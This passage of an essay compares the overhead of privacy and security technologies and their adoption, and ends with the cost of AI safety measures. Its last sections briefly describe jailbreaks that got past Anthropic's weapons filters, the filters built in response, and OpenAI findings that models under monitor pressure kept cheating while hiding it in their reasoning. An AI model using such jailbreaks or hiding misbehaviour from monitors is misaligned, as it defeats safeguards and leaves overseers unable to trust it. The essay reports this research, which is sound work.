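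A Moore-style trend does no better. From 2011 to 2016, the time to refresh a bit fell about eightfold a year. Extending that trend to 2025 gives a prediction of about a third of a nanosecond, less than an ordinary processor instruction takes. The actual time was about five million times longer, because improvement slowed to about 1.5-fold a year after 2016.

SNARK overhead, by contrast, stayed flat in the year before March 2025, then fell about 50-fold by 2026. Someone extrapolating from the recent trend would have been too pessimistic in early 2025 and could easily be too optimistic now.

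Many separate inventions can add up to a smooth trend, as they did in chip making, if they come often enough and none of them dominates. But the size of a garbled AND gate fell only three times in about 35 years, in 1999, 2015 and 2021, which is too few drops to forecast the next one.

Demand may still affect how often such steps come. *ZK in the Cryptographic Landscape* argues that SNARKs became practical before FHE partly because blockchain companies invested billions of dollars in them. This resembles Wright's law, except that the money buys research instead of production experience. Funding continued through the flat year before March 2025, which suggests that money alone is not enough. The chapter says SNARKs also had a structural advantage, because a prover can run the program at full speed and do the slow cryptographic work afterwards, whereas FHE slows down every operation.

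### How low can the costs go?

In theory, FHE can have surprisingly low overhead. Let λ be the security parameter, meaning that breaking the encryption takes about 2^λ steps. Stehlé and Steinfeld's *Faster Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2010) reduced the work per gate in Gentry's scheme to roughly λ^3.5, so doubling λ multiplied the work by about 11. Gentry, Halevi and Smart's *Fully Homomorphic Encryption with Polylog Overhead* then gave a method whose work per gate grows only as a power of the logarithm of λ. If that power were 3, doubling λ from 128 to 256 would multiply the work by only about 1.5.

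They achieved this by packing many values into each ciphertext and rearranging them between operations, so that each operation processes many values at once. The circuit therefore needs at least about λ gates that can run in parallel. The result covers only how the overhead grows. Bootstrapping and the size of the ciphertexts, which Gentry and colleagues call inherently large in their slides, leave a large constant factor, so encrypted language models remain about 10,000 times slower than unencrypted ones despite packing.

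Nobody has proved that the constant must stay large. *ZK in the Cryptographic Landscape* reports the pessimists' view that noise and ciphertext growth might impose overhead that can't be removed. In 2019, Gentry and Halevi showed that part of the growth is avoidable, because a server can compress its encrypted results to nearly the size of the plain data. The server still needs the larger ciphertexts while it computes.

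An obstacle that is harder to overcome is that the server can't see the data. Bian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Understanding Virtual Machines over Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, reviewed more than 125 works and concluded that this fundamentally constrains encrypted programs. To look up one entry in a table of a million, an ordinary computer reads just that entry. A server that doesn't know which entry it needs must normally process all of them, so the overhead grows with the table. In 2023, Wei-Kai Lin, Ethan Mook and Daniel Wichs found a way to avoid this by converting the table in advance into a much larger structure that supports fast encrypted lookups, but their method is still far from practical.

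SNARKs have an even better theoretical result. In *Proving as Fast as Computing* (2022), Noga Ron-Zewi and Rothblum constructed proofs for which the prover's work is at most a constant multiple of the circuit's size. But each proof leaves a fixed chance of accepting a false statement. If that chance is one half, reducing it to one in 2¹²⁸ by simple repetition takes 128 times the work. The result also starts from a circuit, so it limits only B in Thaler's formula, F × B, and not the work added by turning the program into a circuit.

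The same caveat applies to Spjeldnæs (2025), who calculated that one type of proof would add only 21% to 28% to the work of evaluating a circuit, though the formula given for this yields 20% to 27%. No deployed system has overhead nearly that low.

Cryptographers proved a limit on how small garbled circuits could be, then got around it. Zahur, Rosulek and Evans showed that no scheme of a certain broad type could garble an AND gate with fewer than two ciphertexts, or 256 bits with 128-bit labels. All the practical schemes of the time were of that type. Rosulek and Roy later needed only 197 bits. They cut each label in half and made the way Bob combines the halves depend on random marker bits, which the earlier proof had not allowed for. In 2025, Hanlin Liu and colleagues reached one bit per gate using homomorphic encryption, which replaces most of the traffic with extra computation.

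MPC also faces a physical limit. Light in a fibre takes about 50 milliseconds to travel 10,000 kilometres, so a message and its reply take at least 100 milliseconds between continents that far apart. Cryptographers can reduce the total delay by designing protocols that need fewer of these rounds.

Differential privacy has mathematical limits that apply to every possible method. Suppose a method with an epsilon of 0.1 publishes the populations of two hamlets, one empty and one with ten residents. Because the populations differ by ten people, any result can be at most e^(10 × 0.1), or about 2.7, times as likely for one hamlet as for the other. A number below five would be close to correct for the empty hamlet but off by more than five for the other, and the method can't make it likely for the first without also making it fairly likely for the second. For at least one of the hamlets, the published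 number therefore has at least about a 27% chance of being off by five or more.

1. For the empty hamlet, the number is below five with a probability of at least 1 − q.
2. For the other hamlet, it must then be below five with a probability of at least (1 − q)/2.7.
3. A number below five is off by more than five when the truth is ten, so q is at least (1 − q)/2.7, which makes q at least 27%.

The problem gets worse with more questions. Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed in 2003 that if a statistician answers enough counting questions about n people with errors well below √n, an attacker can reconstruct almost the entire dataset. For 10,000 people, √n is 100, or 1% of the population, while for a million people it is 1,000, or 0.1%.

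No such formula exists for the labour of formal verification. Rice's theorem, from 1953, rules out a tool that can settle every question about what every program does, but people rarely write programs whose correctness is that hard to decide. The more practical limit is that someone has to work out what the program should do.

### Buterin's forecast

In September 2026, Buterin gave a 60% chance that SNARKs, FHE and program obfuscation will all eventually cost less than ten times as much as ordinary computation, and a 33% chance that the extra cost will be close to zero. A $1 million computing bill would rise to $9 million at nine times the cost, but would barely change if the extra cost were close to zero.

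General-purpose SNARKs would need to improve another 2,000-fold to bring their overhead down to a factor of ten. That would take about 20 years at their average rate since 2013, or under eight at the rate since 2022. Encrypted language models would need to improve about 1,000-fold.

Obfuscation is much further away. In July, Buterin thought diamond iO might need only a few more optimisations to work for a few uses, but getting it to work at all is much easier than getting it to run with less than ten times the computation of the plain program. The forecast requires all three technologies to succeed, so it can't be more likely than success in obfuscation.

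Nobody has proved that any of the three must use more than ten times the resources of ordinary computation, and "eventually" sets no deadline. Even so, 60% seems high for all three together, especially if they have to handle arbitrary programs. For SNARKs on very regular calculations, 60% may be too low. More than a decade ago, Thaler's protocol for such calculations already used 10 to 100 times the resources of ordinary computation.

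## Which protections were deployed, narrowed, replaced or dropped

A tenfold overhead, the level in Buterin's forecast, would still be far too high for some protections to be adopted. Software companies have usually refused defences that slow a program by more than about 10%. But in 2008, Danish farmers traded production rights through an MPC calculation that took roughly 200,000 times as long as the unprotected one, and the organisers were satisfied enough to run it again.

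### The 10% rule

The limit of about a tenth comes from defences against memory attacks. Programs written in C and C++ don't automatically check that they stay within the memory they have set aside, so an attacker who sends too much data can overwrite other data, such as the address of the code that runs next. In *SoK: Eternal War in Memory* (2013), Szekeres, Payer and colleagues reviewed 30 years of proposed defences and found that those with an overhead of more than roughly 10% tended not to gain wide adoption. Some people in the industry put the limit at 5%.

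| Protection | Overhead factor | In wide use by 2013? |
|---|---|---|
| Processor refuses to run data as code | about 1 | yes |
| Second copy of return addresses, kept in software | under 1.065 | no |
| Random location for the main program on Linux | about 1.1 | rarely |
| Encryption of every variable in memory | 1.15 | no |
| SoftBound, which checks the bounds of every pointer | 1.67 | no |
| Tracking of untrusted data through the program | over 2 | no |
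| An early bounds checker by Jones and Kelly | 11 to 12 | no |

The Linux row suggests that slower performance did discourage adoption. Distributions already placed software libraries at random addresses, which makes attacks harder, but most left the main program at a fixed address to avoid the 10% slowdown. The slowdown was much smaller on 64-bit processors, and from about 2016 Ubuntu and other distributions randomised the main program's address too.

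Still, the rule comes from comparing existing defences, not from an experiment, and those defences differed in more than speed. PointGuard, which encrypted pointers, failed mainly because it didn't work with existing code. Keeping a second copy of return addresses had low enough overhead to pass the 10% test but had not spread by 2013. Low overhead also doesn't show that a defence works well. Szekeres and colleagues showed that attackers could defeat every protection then in use, and *SoK: On the Fragility of Memory Error Exploit Mitigations*, by Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert, describes how attackers have kept bypassing new defences since then.

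People tolerate so little overhead from memory defences because they slow down everything a program does, for every user. A company that keeps 10,000 servers fully busy would need 1,000 more to make up for a 10% slowdown, and 6,700 more for SoftBound. Most of its customers would never notice the attacks that the defences prevented.

MPC and SNARKs usually protect a much smaller amount of computing. If a business needs to protect one millisecond of computing a day, a millionfold overhead adds about 17 minutes of processor time a day. The business will pay for that if the result is valuable and no cheaper method gives the same guarantee.

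### Where people accepted huge factors

The Danish auction met both conditions. Thousands of farmers held contracts to supply sugar beet to Danisco, the only company in Denmark that processed it. When the EU cut its support for sugar beet, farmers urgently needed a way to trade these contracts, so that production could move to the farms where it paid best. Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues, in *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live?*, describe how the auction worked:

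1. Each of 1,229 bidders stated how much they would buy or sell at each of 4,000 possible prices. Software on their computer split the numbers into encrypted shares.
2. Danisco, the growers' association and the researchers each ran one laptop. The laptops added up the shares to get shares of total supply and total demand at every price, without revealing any bid.
3. They securely compared supply with demand at the middle price, discarded the half of the range that could not contain the answer, and repeated this until one price was left. That took about 12 comparisons, since 2¹² is 4,096.

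The computation took about half an hour. Without protection, a laptop could add up the nine million numbers in about a hundredth of a second, roughly 200,000 times faster. But the farmers had no usable unprotected version. They were reluctant to show Danisco their bids, which would have revealed how productive their farms were while it was renegotiating their contracts. Danisco could not leave the auction to the growers either, because some contracts served as security for money that farmers owed it. A consultancy could have acted as a trusted middleman, but it would have cost much more than running three laptops for half an hour.

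The largest cost was the researchers' labour, which the Danish Strategic Research Council helped to fund. Bogetoft and colleagues acknowledge that having a free research team doesn't prove the method was commercially viable, though later auctions could reuse the software. They also kept the cost down by choosing semi-honest security and leaving out protection against cheating bidders. The organisers wanted a cheap electronic exchange whether or not it was secure, so privacy was only part of the attraction, but 78% of the farmers surveyed agreed that keeping their bids confidential was important.

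Users of the cryptocurrency Zcash had to do the computation that SNARKs require. When it launched in 2016, making a private payment took around 40 seconds and over three gigabytes of memory. No less demanding method could hide the sender, the recipient and the amount on a public ledger while proving that the money was real. An upgrade in 2018 cut the time to a few seconds and the memory to about 40 megabytes, but most Zcash payments were still public for years. The high overhead did not prevent the launch, but it probably kept many people from making private payments.

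### Statistics, advertising and browsers

Companies also use MPC to collect statistics from phones and browsers. Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh designed Prio for this purpose in 2017. Each phone splits its answer into shares for several servers, which add them up as Alice, Bob and Carol did with their salaries. The phone also has to prove that its answer is allowed, because otherwise one phone could answer a yes-or-no question with "a million" and ruin the total.

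In one test, Prio took about six times as long as collecting the answers without privacy protection. Apple and Google used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to measure how well their exposure notification system was working. The Internet Security Research Group, a non-profit, and the US National Institutes of Health ran the two servers. Adding up counts takes so little computing that six times as much is still little. Health authorities would also have had trouble persuading people to share unprotected data about their infections.

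Mihaela Ion and colleagues at Google described a deployed protocol that measures how much people spent at a shop after seeing its advert. Google knows who saw the advert and the shop knows who bought something, but neither wants to hand over its list. Each chooses a secret exponent, raises every customer's code to that power, and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a large prime.

Suppose the prime is 23, a customer's code is 5, and the exponents are 3 for Google and 7 for the shop. Google turns the 5 into 10, and the shop turns that 10 into 14. If the shop starts instead, it turns the 5 into 17, and Google turns the 17 into 14. The two sides can therefore find customers on both lists by looking for matching final values. They shuffle these values to hide whose they are. The shop encrypts the amounts spent so that Google can add them up without reading them.

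Ion and colleagues chose this fairly old method because it sends little data. They could run the computation slowly in the background, so the amount of data sent mattered more to them than processor time. The two companies bore the cost and got a figure that they could otherwise have calculated only if one saw the other's records.

Verified cryptographic code spread through browsers for a different reason, which is that it gave browser makers a stronger guarantee without slowing down their products. Mozilla put code from the HACL* library into Firefox in 2017 and reported that it ran faster than the code it replaced. Researchers had already done the expensive work of writing the proofs. Browser makers still had to review the code and fit it into their build systems, but they had to do that for unverified code too.

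### Apple's small encrypted lookups

Apple made homomorphic encryption practical by using it only for small tasks. iPhones can use it to look up unknown callers and to recognise landmarks in photos. For a landmark, the phone turns the part of the photo that may show one into a list of numbers, encrypts the list and sends it to Apple. The server compares the encrypted list with a database of landmarks and returns an encrypted result. These comparisons need only a few multiplications in a row, so the server can avoid bootstrapping.

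Apple divides the database into groups of similar entries so that the server doesn't have to process all of it for every query. If a million entries were split into 1,000 equal groups and the phone specified which group to search, the server would process only 1,000 entries.

The server can then see which group the phone's query is for, which may reveal what kind of place is in the photo. To hide this, Apple's phones mix in fake queries and send everything through a relay that conceals the user's network address. Apple therefore reduced computation by encrypting less of the query, and protected the exposed information with two methods that need less computation.

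Apple handles AI requests that are too large for the phone with Private Cloud Compute, which it announced in June 2024, rather than with homomorphic encryption. Servers built with Apple's own chips decrypt the request and run the model at normal speed. Apple designed them to delete the data afterwards and lets outside researchers inspect their software. Apple pays for the servers itself, and it would have needed thousands of times as many with fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), which has an overhead factor of about 10,000 for language models.

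### TEEs as a cheaper substitute

Other companies have made a similar choice using trusted execution environments (TEEs). Before sending data to a TEE, the user's device requests an attestation, which is a statement of what software is running, signed with a key that is stored in the chip and certified by the chip's manufacturer. If the attestation matches the expected software, the device encrypts the data and sends it. The TEE decrypts the data internally, where the machine's owner should not be able to read it.

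In 2024, Jianwei Zhu and colleagues at Phala Network measured how much running language models in a TEE slowed them down on Nvidia's H100. The slowdown was below 7% for most typical queries and close to zero for larger models and longer texts. Calculations on the GPU ran at almost normal speed, and most of the slowdown came from encrypting the data that passed between the GPU and the main processor. Phala sells computing in TEEs, so it has a reason to favor low figures, but the explanation makes sense because a language model does a great deal of calculation for each word that enters or leaves the GPU.

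Meta chose trusted execution environments (TEEs) for AI features in WhatsApp, and Google chose them for some of its AI services. An answer that takes ten seconds without protection would take less than 10.7 seconds in a TEE. Under fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), with an overhead factor of 10,000, it would take about 28 hours. *Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference in Practice* (Andreoletti, Rudi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the alternatives and concluded that TEEs make large-scale private inference possible today, while FHE is a long-term goal.

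The weakness of a TEE is that its user has to trust the chip and its manufacturer. In *Does FHE deserve this much attention?*, Miha Stopar points to TEEs' long history of broken attestation and of side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as timing. In 2018, an attack called Foreshadow extracted attestation keys from Intel's TEE. An attacker with such a key can make an unprotected machine look like a protected one. In 2025, an attack called TEE.fail recovered attestation keys from current Intel and AMD server systems by reading encrypted traffic between the processor and its memory, using equipment that cost under $1,000.

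Intel and AMD replied that their TEEs were not meant to withstand physical attacks of this kind. That is a serious exception, because the user is trying to keep out the machine's owner, who usually has physical access to the hardware. A large cloud company has guards, cameras and a reputation to protect, so the risk there may be small. A user who rents a GPU from an unknown person online has much less reason to trust the attestation.

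FHE does not always remove the need for trust either. Stopar notes that many blockchain systems based on FHE rely on a committee to hold the decryption key, so enough members acting together could read everything. But for a single user who keeps their own key, FHE gives a guarantee that no TEE can match. Most companies have decided that this guarantee isn't worth a 10,000-fold slowdown when another protection slows computation by only 7%.

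### Digital's secure kernel

For some projects that companies dropped, it is hard to tell whether the protection was too expensive or too few people wanted it. In the 1980s, Digital Equipment Corporation developed a security kernel for its VAX computers that let people with different security clearances share a machine. The kernel had almost 50,000 statements. Digital aimed for A1, the highest class in the Orange Book, the US government's criteria for secure computers. A1 required a formal proof that the system's design met a security model, but not that the code did.

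Digital began planning the kernel in 1981, had a research prototype by 1984 and started full trials with customers in late 1989. It cancelled the kernel in 1990. Steven Lipner, the manager responsible, said that the market was too small and that Digital would have lost money selling it. Digital had paid for development itself, and it could not count on foreign sales to recover the money because the US tightly restricted exports of such systems.

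The high cost and weak demand were connected. By the time the kernel was ready, the VAX model it ran on was slower and more expensive than newer ones, and many customers had moved from shared computers to workstations. To save development time, Digital had left out support for Ethernet, the standard way to connect computers, and potential users complained. A product that took less work to verify could have reached the market sooner, while more people still wanted it.

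Other companies had similar trouble. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 copies of the original SCOMP, the first system to reach A1, and never recovered its costs. When the company considered a new version, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5% over the class below. Government agencies often asked for strong security when they invited bids, then waived the requirement.

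### Intel's memory checks

Intel designed its Memory Protection Extensions (MPX) to reduce the overhead of bounds checks by building them into the processor. If a program had an array of ten numbers, MPX recorded where the array began and ended, and stopped the program when it tried to use an eleventh. Processors with MPX went on sale in 2015.

The MPX hardware did not speed up the checks enough. Oleksii Oleksenko and colleagues measured an average slowdown of about 50%, not much better than the 67% for SoftBound, which needed no special hardware. MPX also couldn't detect when a program used memory it had already freed, and some programs needed substantial changes to work with it. Software developers and their users would have borne these burdens, while Intel supplied the instructions.

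The engineer Dave Hansen gave the official reasons for removing MPX from Linux in *Merge tag 'mpx-for-linus'*: programs had to be recompiled to use it, the main Linux compiler was dropping support, and MPX had failed to gain wide adoption. Linux was the only mainstream operating system that had ever widely supported it. According to Schimpe's patch for the debugging tool *gdb*, Intel listed the feature as removed in 2019. Hansen's reasons don't include speed, but a slowdown five times the usual limit must have been a large part of why so few people adopted MPX. The later success of other methods shows that there was demand for memory safety.

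### Google's Privacy Sandbox

Google announced the Privacy Sandbox in 2019 as a replacement for third-party cookies, which let advertisers follow people from one website to another. In one of its tools, Topics, the browser inferred a user's interests from their browsing history and sent a few to advertisers, sometimes adding a random one. Other tools reported the results of adverts with noise added for differential privacy.

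Websites funded by advertising bore most of the cost. In tests that Google published in July 2024, removing third-party cookies cut the revenue of websites using Google Ad Manager by 34%, or by 20% with the Privacy Sandbox in place. If cookies were going to disappear anyway, adopting the Sandbox would therefore raise a website's revenue by 21%, from $66 to $80 for every $100 it had earned with cookies. But if cookies remained available, the website could keep the whole $100 by continuing to use them.

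That same month, Google decided to keep third-party cookies in Chrome. In October 2025 it retired most of the Sandbox. Chavez, the Google vice-president in charge of the project, attributed this to low adoption and industry feedback about the tools' expected value (*Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*, 2025).

Grib, Verna and colleagues (2026) confirm in *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox* that adoption was low. They visited the 10,000 most popular websites every week for six months and recorded which tools ran. Most tools had only a handful of users, and their activity was falling before Google announced the retirement. Earlier studies had found Topics on 30% to 40% of websites during testing, though much of that use was experimental. Companies probably lost interest once they no longer had to prepare to operate without cookies, but the weekly measurements began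 too late to test this directly.

One part of the Sandbox, CHIPS, did spread. It gives an outside service a separate cookie for each website where the service appears, so a chat window can recognise a customer on one shop's site without tracking them to another. Grib and colleagues found CHIPS on half of the websites, though three-quarters still used ordinary third-party cookies as well. CHIPS required little change to existing services, and advertisers did not have to rebuild how they choose and measure adverts.

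These cases suggest that making a technology cheaper may not create a market for it. Intel's Heracles chip makes FHE far faster, but Itdaily's *Intel Heracles chip keeps your secrets* points out that few people have FHE workloads to run on it. This is partly because FHE has been so slow, so demand may grow as it gets faster. But people who are satisfied with TEEs may have little reason to switch.

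### When a rule or a platform decides

Governments and large companies can bring a protection into use before ordinary customers would choose it. The US government tried this with the Orange Book. A 1987 policy required agencies that handled national security information to use systems of at least class C2, and officials promoted it with the slogan "C2 by '92". C2 systems had to control who could open which files and record what users did, but they did not need a formal proof.

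Between two and four systems passed an evaluation each year until 1991, and the number rose to 17 in 1994, according to *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015). Of the 76 evaluations completed from 1984 to 1998, 32 were at C2, 28 were at B1, the next class up, and only 15 were at the three highest classes. After the change of policy, no company began a new system aimed at those three classes. The rule worked for protections that companies could add to their existing products, but it did not create a market for the more expensive ones because it did not require them.

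Regulation mattered outside the military too. A 1991 National Academies report cites a market analyst who found that most sales of add-on access controls for mainframes went to organisations whose regulators required them. Lipner is less sure how much the C2 rule achieved, because vendors might have added the same features anyway. By the late 1990s, it was clear that evaluated products resisted attacks no better than unevaluated ones.

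In January 2018, researchers revealed Meltdown, a flaw that let programs read secret data from the operating system's memory on most Intel processors. Linux developers turned on a defence by default. One of them, Dave Hansen, had reported that it typically slowed programs by about 5%, and by about 30% in the worst test. Users could switch it off, but most never made a decision about it. The slowdown was also easier to justify than that of a defence against undiscovered bugs, because Meltdown was a known attack that worked on nearly every Intel computer.

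In September 2025, Apple introduced a memory-safety protection for the iPhone 17 that gives each block of memory a small tag and stops a program whose pointer has the wrong one. Tags are less exact than MPX's bounds, because a wrong pointer can sometimes have the right tag by chance, but they also catch many uses of memory that a program has already freed. Apple set aside processor area, speed and memory for the feature, which is always on for the core of the operating system and dozens of other system programs. Apple could accept these tradeoffs for everyone who buys the phone because it designs the chip, the compiler and the operating system itself, whereas Intel had to persuade compiler developers, operating-system makers and application programmers to support MPX.

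Those in authority can also end a protection. The Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for the whole country without needing the agreement of the people who use its data, and the Department of Commerce later banned it without needing their agreement either. Google, by contrast, depended on other companies to adopt the Privacy Sandbox, though its promise to remove cookies had given advertisers a reason to do so. The UK's competition regulator had been supervising the plan, partly out of concern that it would favour Google's own advertising business. It released Google from its commitments on the day the company retired the tools, according to AdExchanger's *Google Pulls The Plug On Topics, PAAPI And Other Major Privacy Sandbox APIs*.

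## What AI safety measures have been found to cost

Most AI safety measures with published costs add between about 1% and a few tens of percent to the cost of a model. In early 2025, the filters that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from giving advice on weapons added 23.7% to the computation needed to run a model. A year later, the company had reduced this to about 1%.

### Lost ability, development and delay

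*Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a late 2022 essay by Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, divides the safety tax into three kinds. A performance tax is the ability a model loses compared with an unaligned version. A development tax is the money and labour spent making the model safe, and a time-to-deployment tax is the delay before the company can release it.

Leike proposes measuring the performance tax as the extra computation that the safer model needs at run time to match the original model's performance, which is the same as the excess cost. If the model has to write two answers to every question and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it has to write four answers to a tenth of the questions, Leike puts the tax at 40%, but the correct figure is 30% because the model would have written one of the four anyway. The measure works only where more computation helps, and a model that refuses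 a harmless request, for example, will often refuse it again on a second attempt.

The development tax was moderate at the time. Leike's "pretty rough" guess was that InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on human feedback to follow instructions, cost 5% to 20% as much to develop as GPT-3. Aligning a model ten times as large would have taken about the same effort. If that model cost ten times as much to develop, the share would fall to between 0.5% and 2%.

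The delay was also shrinking, from nine months for GPT-3 to about three months, because the team could reuse data and code. But Leike expected these methods to fail on models whose work people can't easily judge, and developers would then need new methods.

*Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) describes how the safety tax changes as a technology becomes more capable. At each level of capability, the tax is the investment that safety requires divided by the investment in capability. Some problems have a solution that, once found, can be applied at little cost, as fire-resistant materials protect even much larger buildings. Others, such as computer security, keep coming back in new forms.

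Cotton-Barratt expects most technologies to have some of both, so the required tax rises to a peak while researchers are still looking for solutions and later settles at a lower level. The height of the peak probably matters most for whether developers manage to meet the requirement. The tax measured on today's models is therefore only one point on the curve, and stronger models could need much more.

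### Safety training

When OpenAI trained the first version of InstructGPT, the model's scores fell on some standard tests of question answering and translation. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the later training recovered most of the loss. *The case for a negative alignment tax* quotes early research on this kind of training, which reported that models with fewer than about ten billion weights became worse at other tasks, while larger ones did not.

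Customers could even benefit. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Computation per word grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, so the preferred answers took under 1% of the computation. However, this gain came from teaching the model to follow instructions. Leike notes that the comparison leaves out restrictions on content, which can make a model refuse legitimate requests.

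The tax is harder to avoid in models that write out long reasoning before they answer. *Safety Tax* (2025) studied models trained in two stages. The first stage taught them to reason but made them less safe, and the second made them safe again but worse at reasoning. Of the two sets of safety examples tested, the one that made the model safer also reduced its general ability more, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025).

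The size of this loss depends on the baseline. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance relative to the model just before safety training. Suppose a model answers 50% of maths questions correctly, reasoning training raises this to 70%, and safety training lowers it to 65%. The tax is five points, even though the finished model is 15 points better than the original. A rival who skipped safety training would have the 70% model, so the five-point drop is what matters for competition.

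Researchers have tried several remedies. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists training on safety examples with shorter reasoning and freezing the weights most important for reasoning while the rest of the model learns to be safe. *SAVeR²* selects training examples of moderate difficulty and uses rewards that software can check. The 2025 survey found that earlier remedies helped but left a slight loss. Comparing such a loss with the 23.7% for Anthropic's filters would require measuring how much extra reasoning recovers the lost points.

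### Filters on questions and answers

Anthropic's filters are classifiers, separate models that screen users' prompts and the main model's answers and block dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company designed them to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving information it would normally refuse to give.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first prototype of its classifiers withstood thousands of hours of attacks but used a lot of computation and refused too many harmless requests. The researchers then switched to smaller classifiers. According to the paper of the same name (2025), running the model with the new version took 23.7% more computation than running the model alone. The new version also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations.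 This increase is only about 19 conversations, so it is a rough estimate.

Attackers later found ways around this version. Some scattered the pieces of a forbidden question through a computer program, and others had the model refer to chemicals as food flavourings. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, responded with an "exchange" classifier that reads each answer together with the question. It was harder to fool but took 50% more computation than the older system. They then reduced the computation in two steps:

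1. A small classifier screens every conversation and passes about a tenth of them to a larger one. Together with newer models and better engineering, this cut the computation 5.4-fold.
2. A probe replaces the small classifier. It takes numbers that the main model has already computed while writing its answer, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds them up to score how dangerous the conversation looks. In one example, this takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with eight billion for a small separate classifier. The probe passes on about 5.5% of the traffic.

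| System | Computation, older system = 100 | Estimated share of the main model's computation | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts | Requests refused on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older classifiers | 100 | 23.7% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 36% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 6.6% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large classifier | 3.5 | 0.8% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

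The estimates assume that the older system added 23.7%, as in the 2025 paper. The last estimate agrees with the figure of about 1% in Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*. Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold saving relative to the exchange classifier, which used the most computation, but the saving relative to the older system is about 29-fold.

The improvement in refusals is less certain. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% of 2025, which would be nearly an eightfold fall. But they also measured the older system at 0.073% on real traffic, and by that measure refusals fell by only about a third. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two before it. At 0.05%, it would refuse 500 requests in a million, and some of those refusals would be correct.

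The cheaper system also seems the hardest to break. Attackers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older system, though a rate based on a single discovery is imprecise. Attackers spent over 1,700 hours on the final system, roughly one person's working year. That labour is part of the development tax, and it doesn't grow with the number of users.

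### Removing dangerous material from training

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the developer's classifiers, so the developer has to limit what the model itself can do. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot announced that it had reduced the hacking ability of its new open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data (AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026)).

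*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts to hacking skills solved 90.5%. The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only a sixth of its gain over the previous model, Kimi K3, which had solved 33.3%.

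Moonshot wanted to avoid extending what freely available models can do. According to Moonshot, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. The unfiltered Kimi would therefore have set a new high among the open models compared, but the released version did not.

The 9.5-point drop was intended, though it also makes the model less useful to people who use such skills to test their own systems. The rest of the safety tax is whatever ability the model lost in ordinary work. The released model scored 65.7% on a coding test, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%, so the loss cannot have been ruinous. Measuring the loss would require giving the same test to the unfiltered version. Removing the data does not increase the computation needed to run the model.

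### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

Many models reason in writing before they answer, and a second model can read this chain of thought for signs of cheating or deception. OpenAI's researchers use the term "monitorability tax" for what developers give up to keep the reasoning useful for this purpose.

AI safety measures can require developers to forgo useful training. *CoT Monitoring*, an earlier OpenAI paper, found that using a monitor's judgement of the reasoning as part of the reward could make a model more capable and better behaved. With too much of this training, however, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing it in its reasoning. OpenAI now aims to avoid putting strong pressure on the chain of thought, so it gives up some of the improvement this training could bring.

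Safety measures may also require developers to use more computation. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues trained a family of models of different sizes and tested how well a monitor could predict certain facts about their behaviour, such as whether they had cheated. The monitor's score is the share of real cases it catches multiplied by the share of other cases it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 90% of real cases and clears 95% of the others scores 0.855, while random guessing scores 0.25.

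OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that a small model that reasons at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. If, for example, the small model needs a quarter of the computation per word but writes six times as many words, it uses 50% more computation in total. The paper adds that developers might also accept a small loss of ability in return for much better monitoring. The comparison leaves out how long users wait, and the researchers trained each model only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

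The tax may be rising. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If stronger models depend less on written reasoning, developers may have to sacrifice more of the models' ability in order to keep that reasoning informative. The tax would then grow with capability, as in Cotton-Barratt's ongoing problems.

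### Interpretability narrows its aims

Developers can also examine the numbers inside a model, which may reveal reasoning that doesn't appear in its written output. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to explain neural networks completely by splitting them into understandable components and working out how these interact. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team now focuses on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

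Explaining a model completely had proved difficult. A common tool, the sparse autoencoder, rewrites a model's internal numbers as a combination of simpler features. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the numbers at a single layer with this reconstruction usually made a language model as weak as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computation. Developers would not deploy the weakened model, but the loss indicates how much the explanation left out. The estimate is two years old, and newer tools may do better. Nanda, Smith and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned away from full reverse-engineering a year before Anthropic's.

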